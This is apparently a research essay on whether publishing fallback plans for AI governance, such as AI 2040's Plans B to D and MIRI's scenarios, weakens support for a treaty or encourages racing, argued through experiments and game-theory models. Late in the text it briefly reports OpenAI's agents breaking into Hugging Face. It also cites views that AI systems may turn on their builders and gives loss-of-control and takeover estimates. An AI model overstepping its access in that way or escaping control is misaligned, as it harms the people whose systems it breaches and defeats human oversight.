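People may misjudge how others will react to a fallback, and their mistakes can also do harm. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) gave one player in each group the role of policymaker, who decided whether to use geoengineering. The others were citizens, who decided how much to contribute to preventing a simulated climate disaster by ordinary means. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. The policymakers expected citizens to stop, so they didn't use geoengineering, although everyone would have been better off if they had.

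Kline (2022), in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering*, calls this "moral hazard anticipation". Ordinary participants played the policymakers in a game, so the result is weak evidence of how experienced politicians would judge the public. But Merk and colleagues cite surveys and focus groups in which members of the public also worried that geoengineering would become an excuse to carry on with carbon-intensive lifestyles. Their own participants did not treat geoengineering as an excuse when they had money to spend.

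People who write fallback plans for AI risk are in a similar position to the policymakers in Andrews and colleagues' work. If they withhold a useful plan because they expect it to make supporters of a treaty slacken, and those supporters would have kept working just as hard, they lose the benefits of publishing without preventing any loss of effort. These experiments are a reason not to treat the fear of slackening as evidence that it would happen, though they don't prove the fear mistaken.

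### Governments and companies

None of these experiments measured what governments or companies do, and Merk and colleagues say policymakers and interest groups might react differently from their participants. Wagner thinks organised interests are the larger worry, and told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on his website, calls the crowding out of emission cuts "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use the technology as one more reason to do too little. This forecast is compatible with the Facebook experiment, because an oil company could use geoengineering as an argument against a carbon tax even if no ordinary reader had changed their mind.

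Economic theory gives the worry some support. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models an economy in which geoengineering begins once the amount of carbon in the atmosphere passes a known threshold. If everyone is certain that geoengineering will continue, it lowers the carbon tax at first and discourages research on removing carbon dioxide, because companies earn less from such inventions when the tax is lower. If geoengineering might stop suddenly, it eventually encourages removal research instead, but in the paper's main calculation this happens only after carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. These results assume that people behave rationally, which players in the climate games did not.

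A few observations of real political behaviour exist, but none is a controlled test. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the case of ocean iron fertilization, a proposal to make the sea absorb more carbon by feeding plankton. Critics had warned that field research would itself create moral hazard. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers and funders turned to other kinds of carbon removal. The article argues for more geoengineering research, so its choice of example is not neutral. The case also involves a fallback that turned out to be poor. If the experiments had gone well, interest might have grown, and nobody knows how that would have affected emission cuts.

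In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, however, Corner and Pidgeon mention research suggesting that when outside powers intervene in wars on humanitarian grounds, rebel groups come to expect more interventions and adopt riskier strategies, and more people die overall. Rebel leaders may be a better comparison for the head of an AI company than Germans deciding whether to buy an offset, because they direct an organisation and have a specific rescuer in mind. A company that expected its government to step in whenever a model became dangerous could also take more risks.

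### How far the results apply to AI plans

The findings on individuals are most relevant to voters and small donors. If these people respond to an AI fallback as they respond to geoengineering, a balanced description will have little effect on their support for a treaty. But most people hear much shorter descriptions of plans. A headline announcing that experts have a backup for AI catastrophe, with no mention of how badly the experts rate it, would be closer to the extreme messages in Merk and Wagner's experiment. Professional campaigners know the subject well and are usually certain of what they want, which by Shin and Milkman's reasoning should make them harder to discourage than voters or small donors.

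How people react to a fallback probably depends on whether they fear it. Plan B in *AI 2040*, which includes hostile measures against China, resembles the risky technology in Cherry and colleagues' 2023 game because one country can start either without permission, and everyone suffers if it goes wrong. Publishing such a plan might make other governments more eager for a treaty.

Plan C, which keeps the American lead, is less frightening to officials in Washington, who might even prefer it to a treaty. The game is also a weaker analogy here, because a failed technology left players worse off than having no technology, whereas the AI Futures Project considers Plan C better than letting companies race. Fallbacks are most likely to reduce effort when they look easy and reliable, as in the 90% version of the game. The technical methods that Seth Herd hesitated to publish fit that description better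 than anything on the AI Futures Project's list.

The experiments provide very little evidence about how governments and AI developers would respond to a fallback plan. A few hundred people may decide whether a treaty happens, and many of them have careers or share prices that depend on the outcome. The average effect on thousands of members of the public could be close to zero even if the plan led one finance minister or chief executive to act differently.

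The experiments above involved snacks, small sums of money and climate change, not AI plans. A 2026 laboratory experiment on AI races is closer, but it is more about racing than about effort towards a treaty. A direct test on donors would be simple. A group campaigning for a treaty could send half its mailing list a description of the treaty and the other half the same description plus a fallback and its authors' ratings, then compare donations. Nobody can run that experiment on heads of government, so evidence about them would have to come from what they did after a fallback became public and how they interpreted its publication.

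## What a published fallback signals to governments

When campaigners for an AI treaty publish advice for a world without one, officials may conclude that the campaigners don't expect to get the treaty and that spending political capital on it would be a waste. This differs from moral hazard, in which officials relax because the backup makes them feel protected. Officials who read the backup as an admission of defeat may be as frightened as before and still do nothing.

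### What publication reveals

In a 1973 paper on hiring, the economist Michael Spence explained how actions can reveal hidden information. Employers can't directly observe an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. If able people find studying easier, more of them will get degrees, and employers can reasonably treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If able and less able people got degrees equally often, employers could learn nothing about ability from a degree. More generally, observers can learn from an act only if people who differ in some hidden way, such as in their private beliefs, do it at different rates.

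Officials can draw conclusions from a published fallback even though the people who publish one usually don't mean to signal anything, unlike the students in Spence's signaling model, who get degrees partly to impress employers. Suppose a government thinks it 60% likely that a group of advocates believes in its first plan. Suppose also that believers publish a fallback 30% of the time and pessimists 90% of the time. Out of 100 such groups, 60 are believers, of whom 18 publish, and 40 are pessimists, of whom 36 publish. Only 18 of the 54 groups that publish are believers, so on seeing a fallback the government should cut its estimate from 60% to 33%.

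If publishing is routine, and 80% of believers do it too, then 48 believers and 36 pessimists publish. The estimate falls only to 57%.

| Believers who publish | Pessimists who publish | Estimate after a group publishes | Estimate after a group stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 57% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Where believers rarely publish fallbacks, governments take silence as a sign of confidence, which gives pessimists a reason to stay silent too. But a government that knows pessimists have this incentive will stop reading silence that way. In each row, the two estimates average 60% when weighted by the shares of groups that publish and stay silent. Advocates therefore can't raise a government's average confidence in them by keeping fallbacks secret, unless the government misjudges how often they do so.

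Publishing a fallback plan signals much less when every group does it, but no group can establish that practice alone. The first group to publish while others keep quiet still faces the full drop to 33%. A large funder could help by asking everyone who proposes an AI policy to include a page on what to do if governments refuse. The page would then be a standard part of a proposal, like the budget, and officials would have no more reason to read it as an admission of doubt.

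Officials presumably care more about whether the treaty would work than about what its advocates believe. Suppose they give it a 50% chance of working if its advocates believe in it and 20% if they don't. Because officials are unsure which is true, their overall estimate is 38% before a fallback is published. Publication lowers it to 30% if publishing is a strong sign of pessimism, but only to 37% if it is routine. A minister who backs any treaty with at least a 35% chance of working would therefore drop this one only in the first case.

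### How expecting failure can cause it

The defeatism argument centres on how a minister who supports a treaty would react to a published fallback. Political will depends partly on what experts say is possible, because few politicians can judge for themselves whether two rival powers could inspect each other's data centres. If the fallback convinces the minister that the experts have given up on the treaty, she withdraws her support. Colleagues who were willing to join a large coalition see it shrinking and withdraw too. When the treaty fails, the experts' pessimism looks justified, although it helped cause the failure.

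A published fallback can discourage officials only if they are undecided and learn about the experts' pessimism from the fallback itself. The AI Futures Project states its odds openly, so nobody has to infer them from the existence of Plans B, C, D and S. If those odds discourage an official, taking the alternative plans off the website wouldn't help.

The odds that Plan A will happen also don't settle whether an official should support it. The authors think it is unlikely to happen, but Eli Lifland estimates that it would be much safer than Plans B, C and D. An American official who reads both learns mainly that the authors expect people like her to reject it. That isn't evidence against the treaty, and she can help prove them wrong by supporting it. The odds might still put her off if she takes them as a forecast about Beijing or Congress, which she can't control.

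Political will also changes for reasons unrelated to what experts publish. In his review of reactions to *AI 2040*, Mowshowitz points to the Covid lockdowns and the trillions that governments handed out in cash, which almost nobody thought possible in January 2020. A commenter in an online discussion headed *AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a sudden rise in political will is one of the most likely ways for the world to get lucky, but doubts that Plan A would be good enough even then, because it wouldn't stop research into much more efficient ways for AI to learn. If shocks like Covid matter this much, a discouraging document may do little lasting harm, though it could still matter in the weeks when a government is deciding what to do.

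### Contingency plans, naivety and trust

Defence ministries plan for wars that their governments are trying to prevent, and people don't generally conclude that the diplomats have given up. Officials used to such plans may expect a fallback from anyone who brings them an ambitious proposal. They have less reason to expect one from a campaign group, since campaigns usually make one demand and don't say what to do if it is refused. A published fallback is therefore probably a weaker sign of pessimism from a think tank that writes policy options than from a group that organises protests.

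A request without a fallback can also look naive. Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. Tyler John, who is working on ways to verify a deal, had the same reaction and still wants "more nimble plans". But *AI 2040* drew this criticism even though it included alternatives. Kyle Corbitt called its politics "quite naive" because he couldn't imagine voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, and another reader called the scenario "pure fantasy". These critics objected to the treaty itself, and four short scenarios about other policies don't make it any easier to negotiate.

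When people say that America or China would never agree, Mowshowitz answers, "Not with that attitude." He adds that if they are right, they should start working out an alternative. He is making the defeatism argument and also asking for a fallback, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a fallback that would reveal very little about anyone's beliefs. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he proposes that people who worry about superintelligence and people who don't should agree in advance on a list of alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of them happened within a set time, both sides would become much more open to slowing AI down. The worriers would sign because they expect the events, and the sceptics because they don't. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but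 doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

Hiding low odds can also damage advocates' credibility. Advocates who privately give a treaty a 10% chance may describe it to a minister as achievable. If she later finds out, she has reason to doubt everything else they told her, including how dangerous AI is, which they most need her to believe. The risk of this is high because people in the field regularly give their probabilities in interviews. Advocates can avoid it by saying that the treaty is worth having but unlikely, and explaining what would make it more likely.

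### MIRI from 2022 to 2025

On April Fools' Day 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a post that the institute had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. On this summary, the post concludes that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, and that thinking of this as dying with dignity will help them do it.

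On the log-odds scale for probability, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is about as much progress as raising it from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky was therefore telling people to keep working and to judge their work by whether it improved the odds at all. He also opposed exaggerating the hope that remained, partly because nobody would have reason to believe people who exaggerated it. The post was a fallback of sorts for researchers who thought their first plan, solving alignment in time, had failed.

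Many readers took Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" as giving up, and a colleague of his had to explain that MIRI was still trying to reduce the risk. One critic called the framing "demotivating and depressing" and noted that a web search for the phrase mostly brings up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The critic preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games that means planning around the few draws that could still win a losing game. The critic considered the two strategies identical and objected only to the mindset the name encouraged.

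Evidence on how the post affected people is anecdotal. In the comments, the writer of the reply reported talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. The writer was unsure how large the effect was. Other readers said the post had persuaded them to start working on alignment themselves. The gloomiest version of its message lasted, at least among outsiders. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast host asks Yudkowsky about a line the host attributes to someone he thinks is a MIRI executive: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

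Yudkowsky wrote his "death with dignity" post for people who already worried about AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how governments would react. It does show that a bad title can obscure most of a careful argument. A minister who heard from an adviser only that a leading AI safety institute had adopted "death with dignity" as its strategy would not have guessed that the strategy was to keep trying.

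The announcement didn't keep MIRI out of politics. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that the release of ChatGPT and other events had led to much more discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers, and calls this "a glimmer of hope". MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that he had assumed the public wouldn't support stopping AI, and that he might have been wrong. This gives the defeatism argument some support, since an expert who wrongly thinks a policy has no backing may not ask for it. But Yudkowsky held back because of a private guess about public opinion, which he could have made without publishing anything.

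MIRI's next major plan, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), handled its alternatives very differently. Written by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, it gives the views of the institute's Technical Governance Team. It describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or regimes locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
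| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development together, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

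Barnett and Scher prefer the first scenario, Off Switch and Halt, and say that each of the others appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They admit that their preferred scenario would be difficult to set up and isn't a complete strategy. They also list about 400 research questions, many of them about the other scenarios. Several are about how to get from a bad scenario back to a better one, for example how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous, or how countries that threaten each other with sabotage could move to an agreement with inspections.

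An official could hardly read the alternatives as a retreat from the first plan, because much of the work on them is about returning to it. Barnett and Scher also concede that there may be no consensus for a halt yet, but argue that countries should still build an off switch, to use if and when they have the political will. A government that thinks a halt is unlikely can agree to this without contradicting itself. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* calls their plan the broadest anyone has published, and doesn't treat the three other scenarios as a sign that MIRI had lost confidence in the first.

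### Recommending one plan and working on another

Greenblatt's list advises working mainly on his Plans C and D, which rely on AI companies rather than governments. This advice looks more like an admission of defeat. Officials who heard only this part could easily conclude that experts no longer expected governments to help.

But Greenblatt posted the list on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers, and advice on where they should work depends on more than the chance of a treaty. A machine-learning engineer may be much more useful at an AI company than in a foreign ministry, even if she wants a treaty. People who believe in the first plan could therefore give the same advice fairly often, so it is a weaker signal than it first appears. Greenblatt later said, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, that *AI 2040*'s Plan A still works reasonably well if governments carry out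 only part of it or do it badly. If so, asking for the whole plan can be worthwhile even if governments are unlikely to carry it out in full.

Daniel Kokotajlo separates his recommendation from his forecast. He told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. He told Lawfare that *AI 2040* is a recommendation, and that it assumes the government does what its authors suggest. Readers who understand this won't take low published odds as a judgment of the plan's quality, but not all readers do. Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan before publication, complained that he couldn't easily tell which parts of the story were goals and which were there for realism, and Mowshowitz reports that many other readers had the same trouble. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, referred them to a supplement that separates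 the two, but an official who missed it could mistake a hope for a forecast and dismiss the authors as naive.

If a safety researcher at an AI company would rather the world stopped building superintelligence, making the company's models safer is her fallback. Outsiders see only the safety work unless she tells them what she would prefer. In 2025, company researchers and outside campaigners argued online about whether researchers with this preference should publicly support a ban or a pause.

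Those who wanted researchers at AI companies to speak up for a halt argued that policymakers look to the companies for signs of danger, and that some elected officials had noticed how rarely employees ask for their work to be stopped. A researcher could support a halt while admitting that she doesn't expect one. Others replied that a ban isn't politically feasible, so the same effort would achieve more if it went towards a modest policy. They also thought that a few dozen employees out of thousands would add little to warnings from famous scientists, and that speaking out could reduce their influence over safety inside the company. Some researchers said publicly that they favoured a global pause and kept their jobs. One who opposed a pause argued that it would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises and let computing power accumulate until the ban ended.

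Officials can misread researchers' silence if they overestimate how freely researchers speak. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher wants a pause, and suppose researchers who don't want one never say they do. If those who want a pause say so only 10% of the time, her silence should lower the estimate slightly, to 47%. An official who wrongly believes that researchers who want a pause say so 80% of the time will lower it to 17%. Company rules on talking to the press could therefore lead a government to think that safety staff are far more comfortable with the AI race than they are. More researchers speaking out would correct this mistake, as would a clear public account of what employees may say.

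People who keep their fallback secret and publish only their first plan may look naive, while people seen working only on the fallback may look content with it. Officials learn most from people who state both plans and say which they prefer.

### Washington's answer in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. The US government's first responses came within two days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he wanted the companies to take the lead on making AI safer.

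On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had resisted calls for AI safety rules. He also called warnings that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*.

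Congress was more divided. MeriTalk reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called the three executives' agreement "a start" and wanted Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a pause. Senator Jacky Rosen asked Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, for an immediate hearing with AI executives. Cruz had earlier called slowing AI down an "impossible endeavor". This is the kind of defeatist statement that critics fear published fallback plans will encourage, but Cruz had his own political reasons to make it and didn't need an AI safety group's plan to suggest it.

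These responses don't show whether publishing fallback plans made the government less willing to act. None of the officials mentioned such a plan, and several other factors could explain the government's reluctance. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump had long resisted AI oversight and had revoked his predecessor's order on it soon after returning to office. He was already quarrelling with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had tried to label its models a security risk. Technology shares slipped at the prospect of a slower build-out. AI had become a political liability for him before November's midterm elections, though this could also have pushed him towards regulation, since many voters opposed new data centres and worried about their jobs.

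The timing doesn't show whether the fallback plans influenced the administration either. In its July report on *AI 2040*, Axios described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. The scenario's four alternatives were public from that day on, and less than ten weeks later Trump was calling the warnings a hoax. But in the same period, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the elections drew closer, and the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown. Isolating the effect of the fallback plans would require a similar government that received the same appeals without them, and none exists.

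Trump's response also shows that the signal won't affect every official. In the worked example, publication mattered because the official took the danger seriously but was unsure whether a treaty would work. An official who thinks the danger is a hoax won't back a treaty however likely it is to work, so its advocates' private beliefs make no difference. If fallbacks discourage anyone in Washington, they are more likely to discourage a legislator such as Rosen, who sees great benefits in AI but has warned that it could cause catastrophic damage without safeguards.

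Amodei had said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, whether or not other companies did. Altman had asked for help with international coordination, which no company can do alone, AP reports. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told them both to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO. His reply suggests that officials can use a company's willingness to act alone as a reason to leave the problem to the company. They can do so without thinking that anyone has admitted defeat, provided there is a second-best option that someone else will pay for.

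## Whether a published fallback legitimizes racing

If Anthropic or OpenAI took David Sacks's advice and slowed down alone, a rival could overtake it. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, as does each government's. *Racing* means developing AI faster than one thinks safe because a rival might get there first. Critics of published fallbacks worry that publishing a plan for what to do if racing happens will make racing more likely.

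Publishing a fallback plan that assumes a race may do harm in two ways. A company can use the plan to excuse a race by telling its staff and regulators that even safety researchers have a plan for racing. The plan may also make other people expect a race, and a government that thinks its rival is about to race may start first. Predicting a race does no harm by itself if the race would have happened anyway.

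Plan D in *AI 2040*, in which the companies race, is mostly a prediction. Mowshowitz describes it as the path the world was on before the US government responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, and is mostly still on. Plan A recommends slowing down, but Richard Ngo thinks that even this could excuse haste. Plan A promises centuries of scientific progress within a few years despite the slowdown, and Ngo complained that *AI 2040* had endorsed faster progress than almost anyone else wants, so opponents could now portray even staunch safety advocates as wanting it too. Mowshowitz answers complaints about the pace by saying that slower would be better, but the question is what people can achieve.

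### A game of waiting and racing

In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to wait if the other waits, but would rather race than be left behind. Suppose two governments each decide whether to wait or race, and the outcomes have these values for the government making the choice:

| | The other side waits | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

Racing against a government that waits is worth only 7, because the winner might lose control of an AI system it built in a hurry. If both wait, neither has a reason to switch, and the same is true if both race.

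Waiting gives a government a payoff 3 higher than racing if its rival waits, and 4 lower if its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 4/7 (about 57%). A government that puts that chance at 60% should therefore wait, while one that puts it at 50% should race, though both would prefer that nobody raced.

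A fallback that makes others expect a race lowers *p*. If it cuts one government's estimate of *p* from 60% to 55%, that government will race. A rival that foresees this will race too, and each side gets a payoff of 4 instead of 10.

Suppose public criticism lowers each payoff from racing by 1, to 7 and 4, and a respectable excuse removes that loss. Racing is then worth 8 against a government that waits and 5 against one that races, so waiting is better only when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

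### How different fallbacks change the odds

A fallback can also change what happens to each side if the first plan fails:

| Fallback | Racing against a waiter | Waiting alone | Both racing | Waiting pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Makes a mutual race safer | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5/8 (63%) |
| Protects whoever waited alone | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 (25%) |
| Cuts the racer's gain | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2/5 (40%) |

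The technical methods that Seth Herd hesitated to publish would make a race safer if they worked, because developers could use them without slowing down much. They would also make each government less afraid of a race, so it would need more confidence that its rival would wait before choosing to wait itself. A government would need less confidence if it had some protection against being the only one to wait. For example, allies could promise chips to any country that fell behind because it kept its side of a deal.

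Secrecy wouldn't remove all of these effects, and the effects of publicity depend on the kind of fallback. If Washington secretly found a way to make a mutual race safer for itself, it would need more confidence that Beijing would wait before choosing to wait itself. If Beijing found out, it would also become less confident that Washington would wait. But if Beijing learned that Washington had protection against being left behind, it would have more reason to trust Washington to wait. A plan to cut the gain from racing can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

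Making a mutual race safer can still be worthwhile if a race is likely. Suppose both sides wait with probability *q* and otherwise both race. If the fallback raises the value of a mutual race from 4 to 5, both sides are better off as long as publishing it lowers *q* by less than (1 − *q*)/5. A fall of two percentage points cancels the benefit when *q* is 90%, but it takes a fall of ten points when *q* is 50%.

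*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A at 15% at most. With *q* at 15%, publishing the fallback would be worthwhile even if it eliminated any chance of a deal. But this result depends heavily on how much safer the fallback makes the race. If it raised the value of a mutual race by only 0.1, a fall in *q* of about 1.4 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

Some people reject the assumption that governments prefer to wait when their rivals do. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports an online conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, who calls the reward for defecting from a pause "insanely large". antra argues that weapons of mass destruction have little use unless other countries know about them, while AI gives its owner power and other benefits even when it is kept secret. antra expects any ban on training new AI systems to last at most three or four years before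 somebody defects.

If racing against a waiter were worth 12 instead of 7, a government would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Reassurance wouldn't help, and waiting would make sense only if something cut the racer's gain below 10. But the gain is that large only for a racer that expects to control what it builds. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons in this respect, because nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on their owners by accident. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A government that believed him would expect to gain much less from winning.

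### Destroying computing power if a deal collapses

*AI 2040*'s plan for a broken treaty is the clearest example of a fallback that reduces what a country would gain by racing. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal collapses, he wants both countries to be roughly where they were before it, so that they don't resume the race with far more computing power.

In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its sites. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own equipment before its rival could seize it. Both would then return to smaller, agreed stocks of computing power that reflected the balance before the deal. If the sites were farther from the rival, a country might keep its data centres, or the two might go to war over them.

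The provision changes several values in the game at once. Suppose that after some years of building, racing against a waiter is worth 9, because the racer has so much more computing power, and a mutual race is worth only 2, because it would be so fast. Waiting is then the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3. If the provision works, racing against a waiter is worth only 4, and a mutual race is worth 4 again. A government that waited alone gets 3, because its rival has lost the new data centres too. Waiting is now the better choice when *p* is above 1/7. Making the resumed race safer would by itself have raised the threshold to 4/5, but the other changes lower it by more.

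Governments would have good reason to plan for the deal's collapse. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. The 48% figure could make governments expect a race. A government that took it to mean a 52% chance of its rival keeping the deal would race in the basic game, where waiting requires at least a 57% chance, but would wait if it trusted the provision.

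The provision does nothing about undetected cheating. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the authors' estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of victory, which they say makes it not worth trying, but replies that China might join the deal and cheat anyway because slowing America down could be a goal in itself. However, the deal would also slow China's open projects. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

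Whether a 10% chance of winning is low enough to deter cheating depends on how much victory is worth. Suppose waiting together is worth 10, and a side that cheats wins one time in ten and otherwise ends up in a mutual race worth 4. Cheating would then be as good as waiting only if victory were worth 64, more than six times as much as waiting. Most governments probably don't value victory that highly, particularly if they might lose control of the AI, but a leader who expected to rule the world might.

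The plan is also weak on smaller disputes. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the two countries have no procedure for settling a disagreement before they destroy each other's most valuable investments. It asks whether the plan is for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". If neither side would destroy data centres over a minor breach, the provision doesn't deter minor breaches. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and that even the scenario's loose arrangement would be a significant improvement.

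Vitalik Buterin approves of the provision for a different reason. In remarks Mowshowitz reprints, he says it would let any of a few countries trigger a worldwide shortage of computing power. He prefers this to arrangements in which a few powerful actors can cut off anyone they dislike while exempting themselves. A country that triggered the shortage would suffer from it too, so it would have less reason to use the power selfishly.

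Governments could also build less computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a version of Plan A that tightly limits the supply of computing power instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If the deal then broke down, there would be less new equipment to destroy, and the resumed race would start more slowly. The AI Futures Project, however, wants more computing power because it would help safety research and let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

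### How Plans B, C and D look to a rival

Plan D describes an uncontrolled race and does nothing to make it safer, so publishing it gives a government little reason to feel better about racing. Publishing it could even discourage racing. If governments saw Eli Lifland's estimate of a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D and concluded that a mutual race was worth 2 instead of 4, waiting would be better than racing when *p* was above 2/5.

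Plan C is more likely to serve as an excuse for racing. A company or a president could present a short delay that keeps the American lead as the responsible choice. Lifland rates Plan C safer than Plan D, so it also makes a race less frightening. A company quoting the plan could leave out that its authors call it a bad one. Chinese officials could also conclude from the plan that even cautious Americans consider staying ahead an acceptable substitute for a deal.

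The effect of Plan B depends on what would trigger it. If Washington would sabotage China's AI projects only after China broke a deal, the threat would reduce China's gain from racing. If Washington would sabotage them regardless, the threat would make both racing and waiting worse for China and give it no reason to wait. Sabotage could push China towards racing if falling behind made it less able to defend itself. For example, if the value to China of waiting while the United States raced fell from 0 to −2, China would wait only if it saw at least a 67% chance that the United States would wait too, up from 57%.

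In these scenarios, the talks end because the United States refuses inspections, so an official in Beijing would see the plans less as penalties for Chinese cheating than as descriptions of what Washington might do anyway. Waiting wouldn't protect China from an American government that had already decided to race.

A plan's short label can also be more alarming than its contents. Mowshowitz summarises Plan B as "Fight China". One reader asked the AI Futures Project for a more realistic follow-up to Plan A, then noticed that it had already outlined its Plan B, which was to fight China. Readers can easily miss that the project doesn't recommend Plan B.

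### The dispute over race framing

Ngo worked on *AI 2040* as a part-time consultant, and the AI Futures Project paid him to write up his remaining criticisms. One is that the whole scenario treats racing as the default. He thinks the word "race" wrongly implies that whoever is ahead is winning. He also expects AI to seriously disrupt domestic politics in both the United States and China well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans would fear AI censorship, Democrats would fear the power of technology billionaires, and Chinese leaders, who care a great deal about stability, would worry about their control over the population.

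Leaders in both countries might then slow AI down for domestic reasons. Ngo points out that even at the height of the Cold War, conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam preoccupied the United States, which could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union. In the assurance game, if domestic disruption lowered the value of racing by 2 whatever the other side did, waiting would be the better choice when *p* was above 2/7, or about 29%. Even quite suspicious governments would then wait.

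If Ngo is right, a plan that starts from mutual distrust could turn a manageable situation into a race. He sees this distrust throughout *AI 2040*, including in its insistence on a fully verifiable treaty. He compares its authors to the mathematician John von Neumann, who he says favoured a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because of flawed game-theoretic reasoning. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a nuclear war. Ngo argues that whether the United States and China will race is still an open question, and that safety advocates should avoid making a race more likely.

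People have worried about race rhetoric since at least 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented *An AI race for strategic advantage: Rhetoric and risks* at a conference on AI and ethics. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite it among works arguing that race rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development.

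Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China in AI back to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. It argues that the idea of a race may misrepresent China's priorities and is undermining international cooperation.

According to Mowshowitz, Thomas Larsen replied to Ngo that people already think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington. Mowshowitz says he has always hated the race framing and fought it for years, but he thinks most readers would dismiss a scenario that didn't acknowledge how little the United States and China trust each other. He also thinks Ngo mixes up two kinds of race. In the current one, American companies push ahead at full speed while the government tries to deny China chips. The other, a deliberate national race, would be a much larger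 effort, and Mowshowitz agrees with Ngo that nobody is running one or is likely to soon.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues unless they have already accepted the safety community's view of superintelligence. But Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" and Mike Johnson's fear that China would overtake the United States suggest that some of the most powerful politicians do connect them.

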